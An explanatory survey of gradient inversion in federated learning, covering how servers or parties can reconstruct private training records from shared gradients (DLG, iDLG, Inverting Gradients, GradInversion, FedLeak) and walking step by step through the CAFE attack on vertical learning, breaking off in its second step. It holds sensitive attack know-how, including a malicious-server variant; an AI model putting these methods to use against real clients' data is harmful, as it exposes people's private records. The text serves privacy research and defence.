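# Recovering training data from aggregated gradients in horizontal and vertical federated learning

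## What federated learning shares and why a gradient contains data

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party keeps its records on its own machines, does its share of the computation there, and sends out only intermediate results, most often gradients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced the method at Google with phones as the parties, so that a model could learn from people's photos and typed words while these stayed on the device. This protects privacy only as far as the gradients conceal the records, and often they do not. Under the right conditions, someone who receives the gradients can compute the records from them, even when the gradients are summed over many records. This is called gradient inversion.

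A model, for this purpose, is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A record consists of features (a customer's income, the pixels of a photo) and usually a label, the answer the model should learn to predict. A loss function scores the model's error on a record. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry makes the error smaller. Trainers rarely do this one record at a time. They draw a batch of, say, 40 records, average the 40 gradients, take one step and draw the next batch. With w for the parameters, g₁ to gₖ for the gradients of the k records in the batch and η for the step size, one step is

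w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

In the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, a central server holds the current model and sends it to a random selection of clients each round. In the simplest version, FedSGD, each client returns the average gradient on its own data, and the server averages these gradients, weighting each client by its number of records. In Federated Averaging (FedAvg), each client takes several steps locally before returning its changed model, which reduces communication. The server can subtract the old model from the returned one, and the difference is still a sum of gradients, though the client computed them at slightly different parameters.

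According to a footnote in the same paper, if the model's input is a list of which words occur in a text and the client sends the total gradient on its data, the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. The footnote adds that the sum of many gradients from a dense neural network "offers a harder target", though attacks remain possible. Most later research on gradient inversion examines how much harder it is to recover data from such sums.

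### Cutting one table two ways

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, extended the idea from phones to organisations and sorted the cases by how the parties divide the data. Take four bank customers, with a label for fraud:

| Customer | Fraud (label) | Monthly income | Balance | Card purchases | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | 2,400 | 3,100 | 14 | 1 |
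| Ben | no | 3,900 | 800 | 41 | 2 |
| Chloe | yes | 2,100 | 150 | 67 | 19 |
| Dev | no | 5,200 | 12,600 | 9 | 0 |

Suppose two regional banks each issue their own cards. The northern bank has Ana and Ben as customers, the southern bank has Chloe and Dev, and both record all five columns. The data is split by row, so each bank holds different records with the same features. Training a model jointly on data split this way is called horizontal federated learning.

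Now suppose instead that all four people have an account at one bank and a card from a separate card company. The bank holds the fraud label, income and balance; the card company holds purchases and refunds. The cut runs between columns, and joint training across it is vertical federated learning, in which each party holds different features of the same records. The bank is here the label party, the party that holds the labels, and the card company is a feature party, which holds only features. (Much of the literature calls them the active and the passive party.)

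The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes horizontal learning as possible among anything from a few organisations to millions of phones, and as producing one shared model that each party can use alone. Vertical learning typically involves a handful of organisations. Each ends up with only its own part of the model, so they must cooperate for every prediction.

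Horizontal and vertical federated learning also differ in what an "aggregated gradient" is. Gradients can be summed over the records in a batch or over clients. Horizontal learning does both in turn, so with 100 clients and a batch of 50 each, the final average covers 5,000 records. But a server that receives each client's message separately gets 100 averages over 50 records each and can attack them one at a time. Secure aggregation prevents this by using a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server.

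In vertical learning, adding a party does not add people. The card company contributes data on the same four customers as the bank. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* that the server does not simply average the parties' models. In the usual design, each party has a different piece of the network, and the server concatenates their outputs. One person's data is therefore mixed with another's only in the sum over the batch, and some vertical protocols omit even that sum.

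### Matching records and announcing the batch

The two regional banks only need to agree on their columns. The bank and the card company have the harder task of matching their rows first, so that row 3 is the same person at both. Otherwise the model would treat Chloe's balance and Dev's refunds as one person's data.

Companies seldom use the same customer numbers, and names and birth dates contain errors. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017), in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution*, cite a census operation in which exact matching would have missed 25% of the true matches. In their own protocol, each party hashes fragments of its customers' names and other identifiers into a coded string. A third party, the coordinator, pairs the most similar strings, so "Klara" can still match "Clara". It then tells each data holder how to reorder its rows. A more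 common method is private set intersection, which lets the parties find the identifiers they have in common without disclosing the rest. As Liu and colleagues note, the parties still learn which identifiers they share. If one party is a clinic for a particular disease, a match reveals a person's diagnosis to the other parties.

Most research on vertical federated learning assumes that the parties' records match perfectly. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on a public corpus of databases drawn from Wikidata, treating each database as a party. Of the pairs that could in principle learn together, only 0.2% matched completely, and 70.9% shared some columns but had no exactly matching records. Two companies that both store customers' phone numbers should be able to match many more records than these databases could. But the paper also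 found very few vertical systems in real use, so the attacks on vertical learning mostly target experimental set-ups.

The parties match their records once, before training. At every training step, they must all compute on the same records in the same order, so they need a shared list of those records, called the batch indices. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the label party picks the record identifiers and distributes them. In the protocol that *CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacks, the server does this. Mathematically, the list is a vector of zeros and ones with one position for each record in the whole dataset and a one for each record in the batch.

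An attacker who knows which records are in each batch can use that knowledge to separate their contributions. Suppose three batches yield the sums a + b, b + c and a + c. Adding the first two, subtracting the third and halving the result gives b. If the attacker doesn't know which records are in which sum, many combinations fit the same three numbers. The CAFE attack on vertical learning relies on this kind of knowledge. In horizontal learning, a client draws its batches privately and has no reason to reveal the indices, but *CAFE* notes that the method would work there too if they were known. The vulnerability therefore comes from the list of batch indices, which vertical training requires, rather than from splitting the data by column.

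Some vertical protocols hide the batch's membership from the party that sees the gradient. In the protocol by Hardy and colleagues, the two data holders choose the batch together, and the coordinator decrypts its gradient without learning which records were used. Jin and colleagues at Visa Research warn that, even among the data holders, synchronised sampling removes the anonymity of the records in the batch and may itself leak information.

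### Three things a vertical protocol may send

In the protocol that *CAFE* attacks, no party can compute the loss from its own columns of the data, so the parties first exchange intermediate results with each other. Each party then computes the gradient of the model's parameters, averaged over the batch, and uploads it to a server. The server now has the model, the batch gradient and the batch indices. Most vertical designs reveal much less. Liu and colleagues use a baseline protocol in which every party's model stays private, and they list CAFE among the attacks on a relaxed version where the attacker can see inside the models.

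Other protocols compute the gradients under homomorphic encryption, which is encryption that allows sums and some products to be computed without decrypting. Given the encryptions of 5 and 7, anyone can produce the encryption of 12 and learn none of the three numbers. In the additive variety one can also multiply an encrypted number by a plain one, but not two encrypted numbers with each other. Yang and colleagues lay out the procedure for a bank-and-shop pair with a coordinator:

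1. The coordinator creates a pair of keys and gives both parties the public one, which can encrypt but not decrypt.
2. The parties encrypt their partial results and exchange them.
3. Each party computes its own gradient in encrypted form, adds a random number as a mask and sends the total to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator decrypts the totals and returns them, and each party subtracts its mask and updates its parameters.

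Here the coordinator sees only masked numbers, while each party learns the batch gradient for its own features. The earlier protocol of Hardy and colleagues, an encrypted form of logistic regression (a simple model for yes-or-no outcomes), has no mask, so the coordinator sees the gradient itself. *Federated Logistic Regression*, a manual page for the open-source framework FATE, describes a similar "arbiter" that computes the gradient and sends it back to the parties. The 2017 paper estimates that adding two encrypted numbers takes a hundred to a thousand times as long as adding unencrypted ones.

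With neural networks, the parties mostly exchange embeddings and gradients instead. An embedding is the output a feature party computes from its own features. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants to predict risk with help from a fitness-tracker maker and a healthcare centre. For each client in the batch, these two feature parties run their data through their own parts of the network and send the insurer the embeddings. The insurer joins them, runs the top part of the network, compares the prediction with the label and updates the top part. It then sends each feature party the gradient of the loss with respect to that party's embedding, which the party uses to update its own layers.

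Each embedding sent up and each gradient sent back in this exchange belongs to a single record, as the equations of Jin and colleagues at Visa show. Each party averages over the batch only afterwards, on its own side, and keeps its parameters and their gradients local. The developers of Flower, another open-source framework, warn in their vertical example that "embeddings and gradients can still leak information".

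### The gradient of a fully connected layer

A short calculation shows why a gradient contains data at all. A fully connected layer is one in which every output is a weighted sum of all inputs plus a bias. Take one of its outputs, for a record with two features x₁ and x₂:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The rest of the network turns z into a prediction and the prediction into a loss ℓ. Let c stand for the rate at which the loss changes with z, that is, c = ∂ℓ/∂z. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, call c the record's sensitivity at this output. If b rises by a small amount, z rises by the same amount. If w₁ rises by a small amount, z rises by x₁ times as much. The chain rule then gives

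∂ℓ/∂b = c, ∂ℓ/∂w₁ = c·x₁, ∂ℓ/∂w₂ = c·x₂

The gradient of the weights is the record multiplied by a single number, and the gradient of the bias is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore recovers the record.

For example, if the record is (2, 3) and the sensitivity c is 0.5, the client sends a weight gradient of (1, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the record, as long as c is not zero. The attacker doesn't need to know the label or the later layers, because they affect these gradients only through c, which cancels in the division.

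If the batch also contains a second record, (4, 1) with sensitivity 1, that record's weight gradient is (4, 1) and its bias gradient is 1. The client sends the sums, (5, 2.5) and 1.5, and their ratio is now about (3.33, 1.67). This is an average of the two records weighted by sensitivity, one third of the first and two thirds of the second, and it matches neither customer. (Sending averages instead of sums gives the same ratio, since both sums are divided by the batch size.) The appendix of *ARES* (2026), a paper on a recent attack, derives the same weighted average for batches of any size and for a fully connected layer at any depth.

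Sensitivities can differ in sign, because raising z may increase the loss on one record and lower it on another. The ratio is then not a true average. If the second record had a sensitivity of −0.25, the sums would be (0, 1.25) and 0.25, and their ratio, (0, 5), would not lie between the two records.

A real layer has hundreds or thousands of outputs, though, and each has its own weights and bias, so each gives its own blend of the same records. *No More Guessing* (2026), which credits the single-record identity to work from 2017 and 2020, calls each blend an observation and describes separating the individual records as the central challenge for attacks of this kind. Sometimes a single output is enough to recover a record. Many networks pass z through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a record whose z is negative at some output has zero sensitivity there. If only one record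 in the batch has a positive z at that output, the sum has a single term, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi show that the ratio is again exactly that record.

The division recovers the input to the fully connected layer. If that layer comes first in the network, its input is the raw record. Image models usually put other layers before it. The attacker then obtains the internal representation, which is the set of values that enter the first fully connected layer for one record, and must still reconstruct the image from them.

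### Attackers and how to score them

An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. Most of the vertical literature assumes this kind of attacker. Jin and colleagues at Visa defend the assumption for servers run by separate organisations, arguing that the lawsuits and damage to reputation from cheating would outweigh any gain. A manipulating attacker departs from the protocol, for example by altering the model or its messages. A server might set the weights of the first layer so that many outputs respond to only one record each, then recover those records by dividing each output's weight gradient by its bias gradient. Such changes can be easy to notice, whereas an honest-but-curious attacker leaves no trace in the protocol.

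The two kinds of encryption described above restrict what an attacker sees while a result is being computed, but not what the result itself reveals. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published output, achieved by adding noise. The noise usually reduces accuracy.

For attacks on images, researchers commonly report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, a measure in decibels of how close a recovered image is to the original. With pixel values between 0 and 1, and MSE for the mean squared difference between the two images, it is

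PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A higher score means the recovered image is closer to the original. At 10 decibels the typical pixel is off by about a third of the full range, and the picture is usually unrecognizable. At 20 decibels the error is a tenth of the range, and at 30 it is about 3%. *CAFE* treats values above 30 decibels as high-quality recovery. Computing the score requires the original image, so researchers can use it but a real attacker can't. The score is also poorly suited to a table like that of the four bank customers, where the share of records recovered exactly is more informative.

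## Gradient matching in horizontal learning and the protection expected from large batches

In most image models, dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient does not recover the pixels, because the first layers are convolutional and slide one small set of weights across the whole picture. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) gets around this with gradient matching. The server in horizontal learning already has the model, so it can make up a record, compute the gradient that record would have produced, and adjust the record to bring that gradient closer to the one a client sent. Many later attacks on horizontal learning refine this method.

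### Deep Leakage from Gradients

The attack (DLG for short) starts from random noise, both for the dummy image x′ and for its dummy label y′. Write G for the gradient that the client sent and G′ for the gradient of the dummy data. DLG then repeats four steps:

1. Run the dummy image through the model, compare the prediction with the dummy label, and compute G′.
2. Compute the squared distance D = ‖G′ − G‖², which is the squared difference between the two gradients, summed over all parameters.
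3. Work out how D would change with each pixel of x′ and each entry of y′.
4. Move both a little way in the direction that lowers D: x′ ← x′ − η · ∂D/∂x′, and likewise for y′.

In ordinary training the data stays fixed and the parameters move. Here the parameters stay fixed and the data moves.

The earlier example of a single record shows how the search works. A client with the record (2, 3) and a sensitivity of 0.5 sends the weight gradient (1, 1.5). Suppose the attacker's first guess is (1, 1) and, to keep the arithmetic short, that the sensitivity is 0.5 for every guess. The guess produces the gradient (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 from the real one. One step with η = 1 moves the guess to (1.5, 2) and cuts the squared distance to about 0.31. The next step moves it to (1.75, 2.5). Each step halves the remaining error in the guess, so it approaches (2, 3). In a deep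 network the sensitivities change with every guess, so the search takes a far less direct path and can end at the wrong record.

Step 3 takes the derivative of something that is already a derivative, so the model has to be smooth enough to differentiate twice. ReLU has a kink at zero, so Zhu, Liu and Han replaced it with the smooth sigmoid function in their test network, a ResNet-56 (a standard image network with 56 layers). They also removed the strides, the jumps by which convolutional layers skip pixels, and gave the network random weights, as at the start of training. Under these conditions DLG recovered single images from four datasets almost pixel for pixel. It also recovered text from BERT, a language model. The attacker searched for the vectors that represent words inside the model, then looked up the nearest word for each vector. After 30 steps, the attack had recovered sentences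 from a conference website almost completely.

Batches were harder to recover, because the search converged too slowly to be useful when the attacker updated all dummy records at once. The sum of the gradients is the same whatever the order of the records, so a batch of 8 images has 40,320 equally correct solutions. The three researchers suspected that this slowed convergence by making it hard to settle on a search direction. When they instead updated one dummy record per step, taking each in turn, DLG worked for batches of up to 8 images and resolutions of up to 64 × 64 pixels. They listed larger batches and larger images among the possible defences.

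### Labels, angles and image priors

DLG has to find the image and the label together, and it often settles on a wrong label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the attacker can read the label directly from the last layer's gradient. This layer has one output per class, and the model turns these outputs into probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the sensitivity of the loss to each output is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that class is the correct one. For example, if a model gives three classes 20%, 70% and 10%, and the first is correct, the sensitivities are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The weight gradient at each output is the sensitivity times the layer's input, which is never negative after a ReLU or a sigmoid, so only the correct class has a negative weight gradient.

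In 1,000 runs on each of three datasets, iDLG identified the correct label every time, compared with between 79% and 90% of the time for DLG. Knowing the label also made the search for the image faster. But its label rule, in this form, requires the gradient of a single record, so iDLG did not raise DLG's batch limit of 8.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, changed the distance. A gradient has a length and a direction. Its length, they argued, mostly reflects how well the model already fits the record, and it shrinks as training goes on. The direction says more about the record itself. They therefore minimised

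1 − cos(G′, G) + α · TV(x′)

where the cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is a simple image prior, meaning an assumption about what real pictures look like: photos are mostly smooth and noise is not. The constant α sets how much this counts. They also replaced DLG's optimiser, which relies on higher derivatives, with the more robust Adam.

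On 32 × 32 photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset and a trained ResNet with ReLU, the old method reached a useless PSNR of 6.9 decibels and the new one about 14. In a separate comparison on a trained ResNet-18, the complete new method scored 20.1 decibels. Reverting to the squared distance lowered this to 15.1, and reverting to the old optimiser lowered it to 5.1, while removing the total variation term made almost no difference. The old method did far better than the new one, at 46 decibels against 18, on the small, smooth, untrained network of the original DLG tests, which is about the easiest target there is.

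Geiping and colleagues also attacked clients that take several local steps. With an untrained network and 8 images with different labels, they reached 16.5 decibels when the client took one step on all eight, and 16.6 after five such steps. When the client split the images into batches of two, the figure fell to 14.7. They also attacked a single gradient averaged over 100 images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a viewer could still tell what the best five showed. Averaging does not obscure every record equally, so a client can't rely on it to protect any particular one.

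*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) made the largest of these early claims. Its attack, GradInversion, recovers 224 × 224 pixel images from batches of 8 to 48 photos from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. It extends the label rule to batches by finding the most negative entry in each class's part of the averaged gradient. This identified more than 98% of the labels in batches of 64 when no label occurred twice.

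GradInversion also added two stronger aids to the search. The first uses batch normalisation, which many image networks apply to rescale their internal values using the mean and variance over the batch. In some distributed set-ups, clients send these statistics along with the gradient. At every batch normalisation layer, GradInversion penalises dummy images whose statistics differ from the client's. The second aid is to run eight searches from different random starts. These tend to find the right object in slightly different positions, so the attack aligns the results, averages them, and pulls each search towards the average.

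For batches of 8 on a ResNet-50, matching the gradient alone gave 10.8 decibels, hardly better than the 10.0 of the initial noise. Using all the aids together gave 12.9, which fell to 11.2 when the averages stored in the model replaced the exact statistics of the client's batch. These are low scores for pictures that Yin and colleagues describe as high-fidelity. They therefore added another test, searching the original dataset for the image most similar to each reconstruction. With batches of 48, this was the true original about 28% of the time. The share nearly doubled when they filled the batches with images that had unusually large gradients.

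*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) soon objected that some of the attacks relied on strong assumptions about the set-up and became much weaker without them. Later debate has mostly been about which assumptions a real server could meet.

### Why a large batch should protect

The gradient of a batch has one entry per parameter, so the attacker has the same number of equations however many records the batch contains. The number of unknowns grows with every record. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a batch of 100 has 307,200. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, proved that when the unknowns outnumber the parameters, at least one other batch always has exactly the same gradient, so even a perfect search can't distinguish it from the real one.

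A small example shows how such a false solution arises. Take three images A, B and C, and let each be a single number x whose gradient is 2x. If A = 3, B = −1 and C = 5, the gradients are 6, −2 and 10, and the client sends their sum, 14. Now replace A and B with 0 and 2. Their gradients are 0 and 4, which add up to 4 just as 6 and −2 did, so the total is still 14. An attacker who arrives at 0, 2 and 5 has matched the gradient perfectly, yet two of the three images are false. Nothing in the gradient shows which two. (The numbers for A and B and their replacements come from a footnote by Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*.)

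More parameters help the attacker. Suppose the model has a second parameter, whose gradient is x². The real A and B contribute 9 + 1 = 10 to that entry, and the false pair contributes 0 + 4 = 4, so the attacker can now reject the false pair. A real model such as ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each parameter gives one equation and each image value is one unknown, the unknowns only outnumber the equations at around 170 images. GradInversion already failed to recover most images at a batch size of 48. Du and colleagues expect the practical limit to be far below the theoretical one, because much of a real gradient carries little information and the attacker's computing power is finite.

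Fan and colleagues go further and think that false solutions are mostly a misunderstanding. They ran iDLG on single images and a small network, and got noisy pictures at 10 to 11 decibels whose gradients lay at a distance of 0.15 to 0.2 from the real ones. When they added visible noise to the real images, the distance stayed below 0.1, so the attack's result fitted the gradient worse than a damaged copy of the original did. The search had stopped too early rather than found a second solution, and restarting it did not help.

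This is good evidence about single images but weaker evidence about batches, because the footnote with the numbers above excludes cases where several gradients happen to add up to the same sum. The two positions are compatible. When a batch has more unknown values than the model has parameters, false solutions certainly exist. Below that point, the real batch may well be the only solution, but the attacker still has to find it, and each additional image makes the search harder.

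*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify how much harder reconstruction becomes as batches grow. It derives an upper limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels, so four times as many images double the limit. The proof assumes that the distance being minimised has a single minimum. This assumption does not hold for neural networks and rules out false solutions from the start, so the formula is best read as a description of the trend.

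Their more informative experiment tested the effect of repeated labels in batches of four CIFAR-10 images. When all four had different labels, the reconstruction they show reached 22.0 decibels. With two sharing a label it was 20.0, with three 18.4, and with all four 14.0. Images of the same class tend to have gradients that point in similar directions. In the batch with four equal labels, each image's gradient had a cosine of about 0.95 with the gradient of the whole batch, so the attacker could hardly tell which image had contributed what. Geiping and colleagues had avoided this problem by using only different labels in each batch, and GradInversion assumes that no label occurs twice, but a phone full of photos of one dog would not meet either condition.

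### Tests under realistic training

In most of the attacks above, a client computes one gradient on one batch and sends it. In federated averaging, the server gets only the total change in the parameters over many local steps, and every gradient after the first is computed at parameters the server never sees. If the server treats the total as a single gradient, the later gradients act as errors.

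In a review published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Du and colleagues measured how quickly this ruins an attack. They scored the results with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to judge how different two pictures look. Lower scores mean a closer match, and they regard anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. One of their attacks adjusts the pixels directly, while the other adjusts the input of an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. The client in this test used its whole dataset at every step.

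| Client's data | What the attack adjusts | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CIFAR-10 images | pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| 4 CIFAR-10 images | generator input | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| 8 CIFAR-100 images | pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| 8 CIFAR-100 images | generator input | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

Every attack had failed by four steps. The result was similar when the client went through its data in separate small batches, which is closer to practice. The attacks failed after three or four batches of four CIFAR-10 images, and after about six batches of eight CIFAR-100 images. It made almost no difference whether the attacker knew the batch size and could imitate the client's steps. The longest run in this test had ten batches, whereas a client with several thousand records would take hundreds of steps.

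Guo and colleagues repeated the test with the attack from *Inverting Gradients*, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 images. Their clients trained for one, two or five epochs (passes through the data) with batches of 1, 8 or 16. When the server knew all the training settings and simulated the client's steps exactly, the best result was 15.2 decibels. When it treated the update as a single gradient, no result was above 11.7 decibels. They concluded that federated averaging resists this kind of attack by itself.

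Geiping and colleagues had reported the opposite, that even 100 local steps on a single image did not degrade the reconstruction. But their learning rate in that test was 0.0001, which barely moves the parameters. The update the client sends is then close to 100 copies of the same gradient added together, which probably explains much of the difference. The attack failed when they raised the learning rate to 0.1, a setting they dismissed as too high for useful training.

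An older comparison by Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, found similar results. They ran nine attacks, including DLG, iDLG and *Inverting Gradients*, in a simulated federated system. Many of the attacks produced good images from the gradient of one record or one averaged batch, but did badly once clients took several steps on batches. Robbing the Fed performed best, but it needs a server that manipulates the model by inserting extra layers at the front, and these layers noticeably damaged training.

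Batch size and image resolution affect reconstruction even with a single step. In another experiment on a ResNet-18, Du and colleagues varied the batch from 1 to 100 images and the resolution from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512 pixels. The attacks did well with fewer than about 30 images of less than 64 × 64 pixels, but did poorly with more or larger images. Even when they recovered the general picture, they often missed the private details. For example, a reconstructed clock had the right outline but showed the wrong time, and writing was illegible.

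### How far the model has trained

Guo and colleagues also trained nine common image models on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked each one throughout training. Reconstruction worked only in the early rounds. For the network VGG-11, the PSNR fell below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds and stayed there. They explain that different images produce more similar gradients in a trained model, which makes the gradients harder to tell apart.

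The model's resistance in later rounds protects clients less than it seems to, since the server can keep everything it receives from the first round on. Resistance in round 50 does not protect records that a client used in round 1. The protection is stronger when clients start from a model already trained on other data, as is now common. Fan and colleagues name pre-trained weights as one reason earlier attacks fail in practice.

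GradInversion seems to contradict all this, because it did better against more capable networks. It scored 12.9 decibels on a ResNet-50 with the best pre-training, 11.8 on one with standard pre-training and 10.7 on a smaller ResNet-18. Guo and colleagues, in contrast, found a ResNet-50 so much harder to attack than a ResNet-18 that a single image recovered from the former was worse than a batch of 64 from the latter. But GradInversion also had the batch's normalisation statistics, which describe the images in detail when the network is capable. A better network therefore gives GradInversion better information from these statistics, which an attacker with only the gradient doesn't have.

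### Help from outside the gradient

The normalisation statistics are one of several kinds of side information that distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Du and colleagues rank these by how easily a server could get them. General knowledge, such as that photos are smooth, is available to everyone. A server might guess roughly what the clients' data looks like and train an image generator on similar public pictures. Clients do not have to send normalisation statistics, and a model's designer can replace the layers that produce them.

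Attacks that use image generators need particular care in evaluation, because they can produce convincing images that depend little on the gradient. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this with GGL, an attack that adjusts the input of a generator trained on ImageNet. When they replaced the client's gradient with random noise and kept only the label, GGL still produced a plausible image of the right class. On CIFAR-100 images, which look different from the generator's training data, it produced nothing resembling the originals even with the real gradient. Such an attack reveals the label and generates an image to match it. The label may be the most sensitive part of a medical record, but revealing it is different from recovering the patient's scan.

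*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise attributes much of the strength of generator-based attacks to training on data like the client's. It leaves out attacks in which the server manipulates the model, partly because clients can detect them. By contrast, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), who review 107 publications in *SoK*, the other systematisation from the same USENIX conference, find that recent attacks of this kind change the model in ways that are hard to detect. They largely agree with the sceptics about gradient matching, finding that it has no mathematical guarantee of success and depends heavily on the set-up. They find that clients are most exposed when they send a ResNet's gradient from a single step on a small batch.

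### Better searches and lower standards

Fan and colleagues dispute the sceptics' conclusion. If earlier attacks failed because they searched poorly, a better search might still succeed. Their attack, FedLeak, changes the search by matching only a selected part of the gradient and penalising dummy data that itself produces a large gradient. The server remains honest-but-curious. It knows the learning rate and batch size but has neither normalisation statistics nor data resembling the client's. To choose realistic conditions, Fan and colleagues identified eight factors that influence such attacks and took common values for them from published studies and industrial software. They report that FedLeak still recovers high-fidelity images under these conditions.

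One result from the sceptics' side supports matching only part of the gradient. Du and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an older image network, using only the gradient of one block with 2.3% of the parameters. Contrary to their expectation, this worked better than using the full gradient, improving the LPIPS score from 0.205, a clear failure by their standard, to 0.088, a success. On the related Inception-v3, using a block with 1.1% of the parameters improved the score from 0.267 to 0.086. In these cases, the full gradient contained enough information to recover the image, but the standard search failed to use it. Any test that reports failure with that search may therefore underestimate the danger.

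FedLeak's case is weaker when clients take several local steps. Its analysis assumes that the server has the exact gradient of the data, as it would after a single step. After several steps, the server can only estimate the gradient from the difference between the old and new models, and the table above shows how quickly that estimate deteriorates. A better search does not by itself correct the error in the estimate.

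Clients may also send much less than a full gradient. When they adapt a large pre-trained model, they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains only some small added matrices. The server then receives only the gradients of these matrices, which give it far fewer equations for recovering the data. Guo and colleagues tested this on vision transformers, a newer type of image model. They recovered small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the face collection CelebA relatively well, so sending few parameters does not make small images safe. They failed on ImageNet at full resolution. Smaller models leaked less, which they attributed to the smaller number of LoRA parameters.

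Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a leak. With batches of eight and five epochs, Geiping and colleagues measured a PSNR of 16.6 decibels and reported a breach of privacy. Guo and colleagues used the same attack, batch size and number of epochs on a different network and dataset, measured 14.6 decibels, and called the result unsatisfactory. At either level, the typical pixel is off by 15% to 19% of the full range. Whether that is a leak depends on what an outsider could learn from the picture, which PSNR doesn't measure. Someone who knows a person may recognize them even from a blurred face. GradInversion's reconstructions scored below 13 decibels even in batches of 8, yet in batches of 48 more than a quarter could still be matched to the right photo. Carletti and colleagues conclude that the usual measures of image similarity often understate the risk from approximate reconstructions.

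## Recovering a vertical dataset when the batch indices are known

Records recur in different combinations over many training steps, so an attacker who knows the batch indices can use the gradient sums from those steps to solve for each record's contribution, much as one solves a system of equations. Jin and colleagues used this approach in CAFE ("catastrophic data leakage in vertical federated learning"), which they presented at NeurIPS in 2021.

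The attacker in CAFE is the server, which uses the model, the batch indices and the batch gradients to work backwards through the network. Step I recovers, for each record, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs of the first fully connected layer. Step II recovers the input to that layer, and Step III recovers the image that produced that input.

### Step I: one bias gradient for each record

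A record's sensitivity at an output equals its bias gradient there. For a batch, the server sees only the total. Suppose four records have the sensitivities 1, 2, 4 and 8 at one output, and each batch contains two of them. (The example uses sums instead of averages.)

| Records in the batch | Sum received |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 |

The batches include all three possible pairs of records 1, 2 and 3. The value of record 1 is therefore (3 + 5 − 6) / 2 = 1, so record 2 is 2 and record 3 is 4. The batch of records 3 and 4 then gives 8 for record 4.

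Suppose the server has the same four sums but no indices. It might assume that 3, 6 and 12 are the sums of the three possible pairs among three records, which would make those records worth 4.5, −1.5 and 7.5. The remaining sum, 5, fits if the record worth 7.5 shared a batch with a fourth record worth −2.5. These four values are all wrong, yet they reproduce all four sums. The server can't detect the mistake from the minus signs, because sensitivities can be negative.

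Even when the server knows the indices, it can recover the records only if the batches overlap in the right way. If the last batch had contained records 1 and 4, its sum would have been 9, which the server could already have calculated from the other three sums (3 + 12 − 6). The values 0, 3, 3 and 9 would then have fit the sums as well as the true values. If the batches are random, enough of them will almost certainly determine the records uniquely.

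Jin and colleagues do the same for 800 records and a layer with 1,024 outputs. Let V be a table with one row per record and one column per output, s the list of zeros and ones that marks the records in a batch, and g the bias gradient the server received for that batch. The objective of Step I is

F₁(V) = ‖Vᵀs − g‖²

The product Vᵀs is the sum of the rows of V that belong to the batch. The server starts with random numbers in V and, after each batch, adjusts V slightly to bring this sum closer to g. Because the clients send averages, each row ends up as its record's sensitivities divided by the batch size, which causes no problems in the later steps.

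The paper's first theorem shows that this objective, averaged over all possible batches, is strongly convex if the batch size K is smaller than the number of records N. This means that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. If the model's parameters also stay fixed, stochastic gradient descent (adjusting V after one random batch at a time) converges to the true V with probability 1, which is not guaranteed for gradient matching.

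If K equals N, every batch is the whole dataset. In the example, the server would receive the sum 15 every time and could not separate it into individual values.

### Step II: the values that entered the layer

The gradient of a weight is the sensitivity at its output times the value at its input. Suppose the four records in the example have input values 3, 5, 2 and 1. Multiplying these by the sensitivities 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives 3, 10, 8 and 8, so the four batches produce weight gradients of 13, 18, 16 and 11. The elimination used for the bias gradients recovers the four products. Dividing each by its sensitivity, known from Step I, gives back 3, 5, 2 and 1.

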